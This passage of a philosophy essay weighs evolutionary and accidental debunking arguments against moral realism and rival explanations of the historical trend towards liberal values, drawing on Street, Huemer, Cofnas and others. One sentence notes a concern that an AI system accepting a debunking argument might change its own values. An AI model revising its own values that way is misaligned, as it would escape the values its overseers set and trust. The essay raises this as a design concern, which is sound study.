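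Street also doubts that the ability to find moral truths could be an accidental by-product of other abilities. Our ability to do astrophysics is a by-product of a simpler ability to learn about our physical surroundings, which was useful to our ancestors. Realists would have to posit a similarly simple ability to detect moral truths and then explain where it came from. Street thinks this ability is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye.

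Realists can point out that mathematicians also begin with assumptions they can't prove. But simple arithmetic can help people survive. If a hunter sees three lions enter a thicket and two leave, it is useful to believe that one is still inside, because one is. Mathematicians could have developed their more abstract methods from such cases. For ethics, realists need either a similar starting point or an account of how reasoning can recognise moral truths without one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that careful reflection can show some principles to be self-evident. People disagree about whether it can, and selection might produce the feeling that a principle is self-evident.

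Cofnas raises a different objection. Most evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs, including belief in special duties to family, are speculative. If a speculative explanation is enough to discredit family loyalty, an equally speculative one should be enough to discredit universal benevolence, and he offers one. If it isn't enough, universal benevolence may survive, but so may the partial values that de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject.

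The dispute matters in practice to anyone designing AI systems to act on human preferences. Dale and Saad point out that such systems could act on values that people have no good reason to trust, and that an AI system that accepted a debunking argument might change its own values.

### If our values are accidents

Neutral selection would remove the bias that worries Street, but people's starting values would still be a matter of accident. A value's chance of taking over would depend on the share of people who held it at the start, whether or not it was true. If it took over, everyone might later find it obvious, but they would probably have found some other value equally obvious if chance had eliminated this one.

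Accident can have the same effect when selection is strong, as when a coin toss decides whether ideology A or B prevails. Suppose A's values are the true ones but the toss favours B. People would then grow up believing in B as confidently as they would have believed in A, so they couldn't tell from their confidence whether they were right.

Each answer about selection thus leads to a sceptical argument. If selection determines values, it may have biased them towards whatever helps people multiply. If it leaves them open, people may hold their values only because of accidents that happened before they were born. If it removes only ruinous values, both arguments apply, the first to values that nearly all societies share and the second to those on which they differ. Street accepts that her dilemma isn't specifically Darwinian, since a similar one arises for any cause that has influenced enough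 of our values and that we can explain without mentioning moral truth.

The best reply to the argument from accident is that it would also undermine well-founded scientific beliefs. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, observes that he believes the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts in his society say so. In ancient Egypt he might have believed that the Sky and Moisture had produced it by mating. We can still know how old the Earth is, because modern scientists have a reliable way of finding out. An accident of birth can place someone in a society that has discovered the truth. So the argument from accident counts against realism only if no society has a reliable way of improving its values.

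If societies adopt the same value independently, their agreement could be evidence that careful reasoning tends to find moral truths. Suppose that some value is true, and that any society that reasons carefully has an 80% chance of adopting it. If ten societies reason separately, the chance that all of them adopt it is about 10.7%. How strongly their agreement supports this explanation depends on how likely the same agreement would be under the alternative explanation.

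| Alternative explanation | Chance that all ten societies adopt the value | How many times likelier agreement is if they reasoned towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, with a 50% chance for each | 0.1% | 110 |
| Selection in favour of the value, with an 80% chance for each | 10.7% | 1 |
| Selection against the value, with a 20% chance for each | 0.00001% | about 1 million |

Agreement is therefore strong evidence against accident, but it is not evidence against a process that favours the same value for reasons other than its truth. If nine of the societies merely copied the tenth, even the evidence against accident nearly disappears, because agreement would be only 1.6 times as likely if the tenth had reasoned its way to the value as if it had arrived there by accident.

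The strongest evidence for moral realism would be independent agreement on values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Universal benevolence might be an example, though few people live by it. Britain's campaign against the slave trade was expensive, but most later abolitions followed Britain's example, so they were not independent. Even a value that disadvantages its holders may spread for some reason other than selection or truth, such as sympathy.

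### Explaining the trend towards liberal values

Huemer believes that history already offers this kind of evidence. Over the past few centuries, attitudes to slavery, torture, war, democracy and the status of women have all moved towards liberalism, which he defines as recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. He infers that people are gradually discovering that liberalism is correct.

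He argues that genetic selection can't explain the trend. If liberal values had always been advantageous, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never were, selection can explain only the illiberal values of the past, which a liberal realist is happy to see debunked. If they became advantageous recently, the change was too fast to be genetic, since racists in the United States, for example, didn't suddenly start having fewer children in the 1960s.

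Huemer also rejects separate cultural explanations for each reform. Slavery might have become unprofitable in an industrial economy, he argues, but it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had made torture and excluding women from voting unpopular in the same period. However, a single cause could have contributed to all these reforms. Industry, for example, also brought cities, schools and newspapers, which made it easier for ordinary people to organise and learn about each other's lives.

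Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers. At any time, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers could go further. Reformers tend to be more rational than their opponents and to have influential jobs, so their small corrections add up. Huemer thinks that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually condemn it. He doesn't think that the injustice of slavery physically caused its abolition.

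The same process would move a society towards whatever values its influential people favoured. In the early twentieth century, many prominent scientists and social reformers in Britain and the United States supported eugenics. Huemer can call this a temporary error, but he has to use his own values to identify it as one. By contrast, when an astronomer's prediction fails, rival astronomers can see that it failed.

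Cofnas explains the trend by self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being abused by the powerful or living in fear of attack, and they demand better treatment when they can. This also accounts for much of the unity that impresses Huemer, since many liberal reforms protect ordinary people from those who could otherwise mistreat them. Cofnas adds that the trend is partly a return to the rough equality among men that nomadic foragers enforced before hierarchical farming societies displaced them.

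Behaviour can also become more liberal without much change in values. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer attributes this partly to new attitudes. Cofnas replies that the rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although Americans disapproved of murder just as strongly before. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, war caused about 42% of men's deaths, yet one warrior told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting and continued only because they couldn't trust their enemies. Such people already want peace without having made a moral discovery, but need someone who can enforce it.

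The order in which groups won rights fits self-interest well. The leaders of the American Revolution proclaimed that all men were created equal but left slavery in place. French revolutionaries demanded liberty and equality, then banned women's political clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why these men applied equality mainly to themselves if they had recognised a general truth about it. Huemer can answer that reformers rarely see the whole truth at once, as with Locke. This reply is fair, but it makes his theory compatible with almost any order of reforms.

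Self-interest can't explain why people have become more concerned about animals, which can't vote or protest, so Cofnas explains it by empathy. He also uses empathy to explain part of the opposition to slavery, citing the sympathy that Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* aroused in readers. A realist could say that empathy is how people perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas answers that biologists can explain empathy by the benefits of helping relatives and those who return favours. Those benefits don't directly explain sympathy for a caged hen or a stranger in a novel, but such sympathy could easily be a by-product of an emotion that evolved for use among family and friends, in which case explaining it still doesn't require a moral truth.

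Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose work Cofnas discusses, think safety explains much of the change. Strangers could bring our ancestors disease and violence, or offer them trade and marriage partners. Selection might therefore have produced a moral psychology that excludes outsiders when they seem dangerous and includes them when they don't. As societies became richer and safer, people's sympathies widened without any genetic change.

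Huemer considers a similar idea and objects that our ancestors had no experience of prosperous societies, so selection couldn't have prepared them to become liberal in one. This objection is weak against Buchanan and Powell, whose theory requires only that some neighbours were more dangerous than others. His better objection is that aristocrats were rich and relatively secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. Cofnas adds that men's oppression of women didn't come from seeing them as a dangerous outside group. Safety therefore explains attitudes to foreigners better than it explains equality within a society.

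The theories predict different things about hard times. If Buchanan and Powell are right, people's sympathies should narrow again when war, disease or scarcity makes strangers seem threatening. If Huemer is right that liberal values are moral knowledge, they should be more durable, just as knowledge of astronomy can survive a famine. Values that disappeared whenever people felt threatened would look less like discoveries, although Huemer could reply that fear distorts moral judgement. A society that stayed liberal through several dangerous and impoverished generations would be evidence for his view. The recent rise in the number of autocracies doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only a few decades and has many possible causes.

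Attitudes to foreigners are also a problem for a theory of moral discovery. In a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6% thought it spent too little, although aid made up less than 1% of the federal budget. We might expect people who had come to see all persons as moral equals to care more about foreigners. Huemer can say that moral progress is unfinished, but explanations based on self-interest and familiarity predict this particular gap in concern.

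Other antirealists give argument a larger role. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2020) lists several causes of the liberal trend, including shared technology, lessons from history, societies' need to cooperate and people's efforts to make their views consistent. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer accepts that moral progress has occurred but denies that realism can explain it.

People who reason consistently can come to agree on values even if there are no moral facts independent of us. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the new state constitution, which declared that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on that basis and won. A realist can say that the court recognised a moral truth, while an antirealist can say that it applied a principle the state had already adopted. If people everywhere begin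 with similar wishes for safety and respect, and have to justify their rules to one another, they could reach similar conclusions whether or not moral realism is true.
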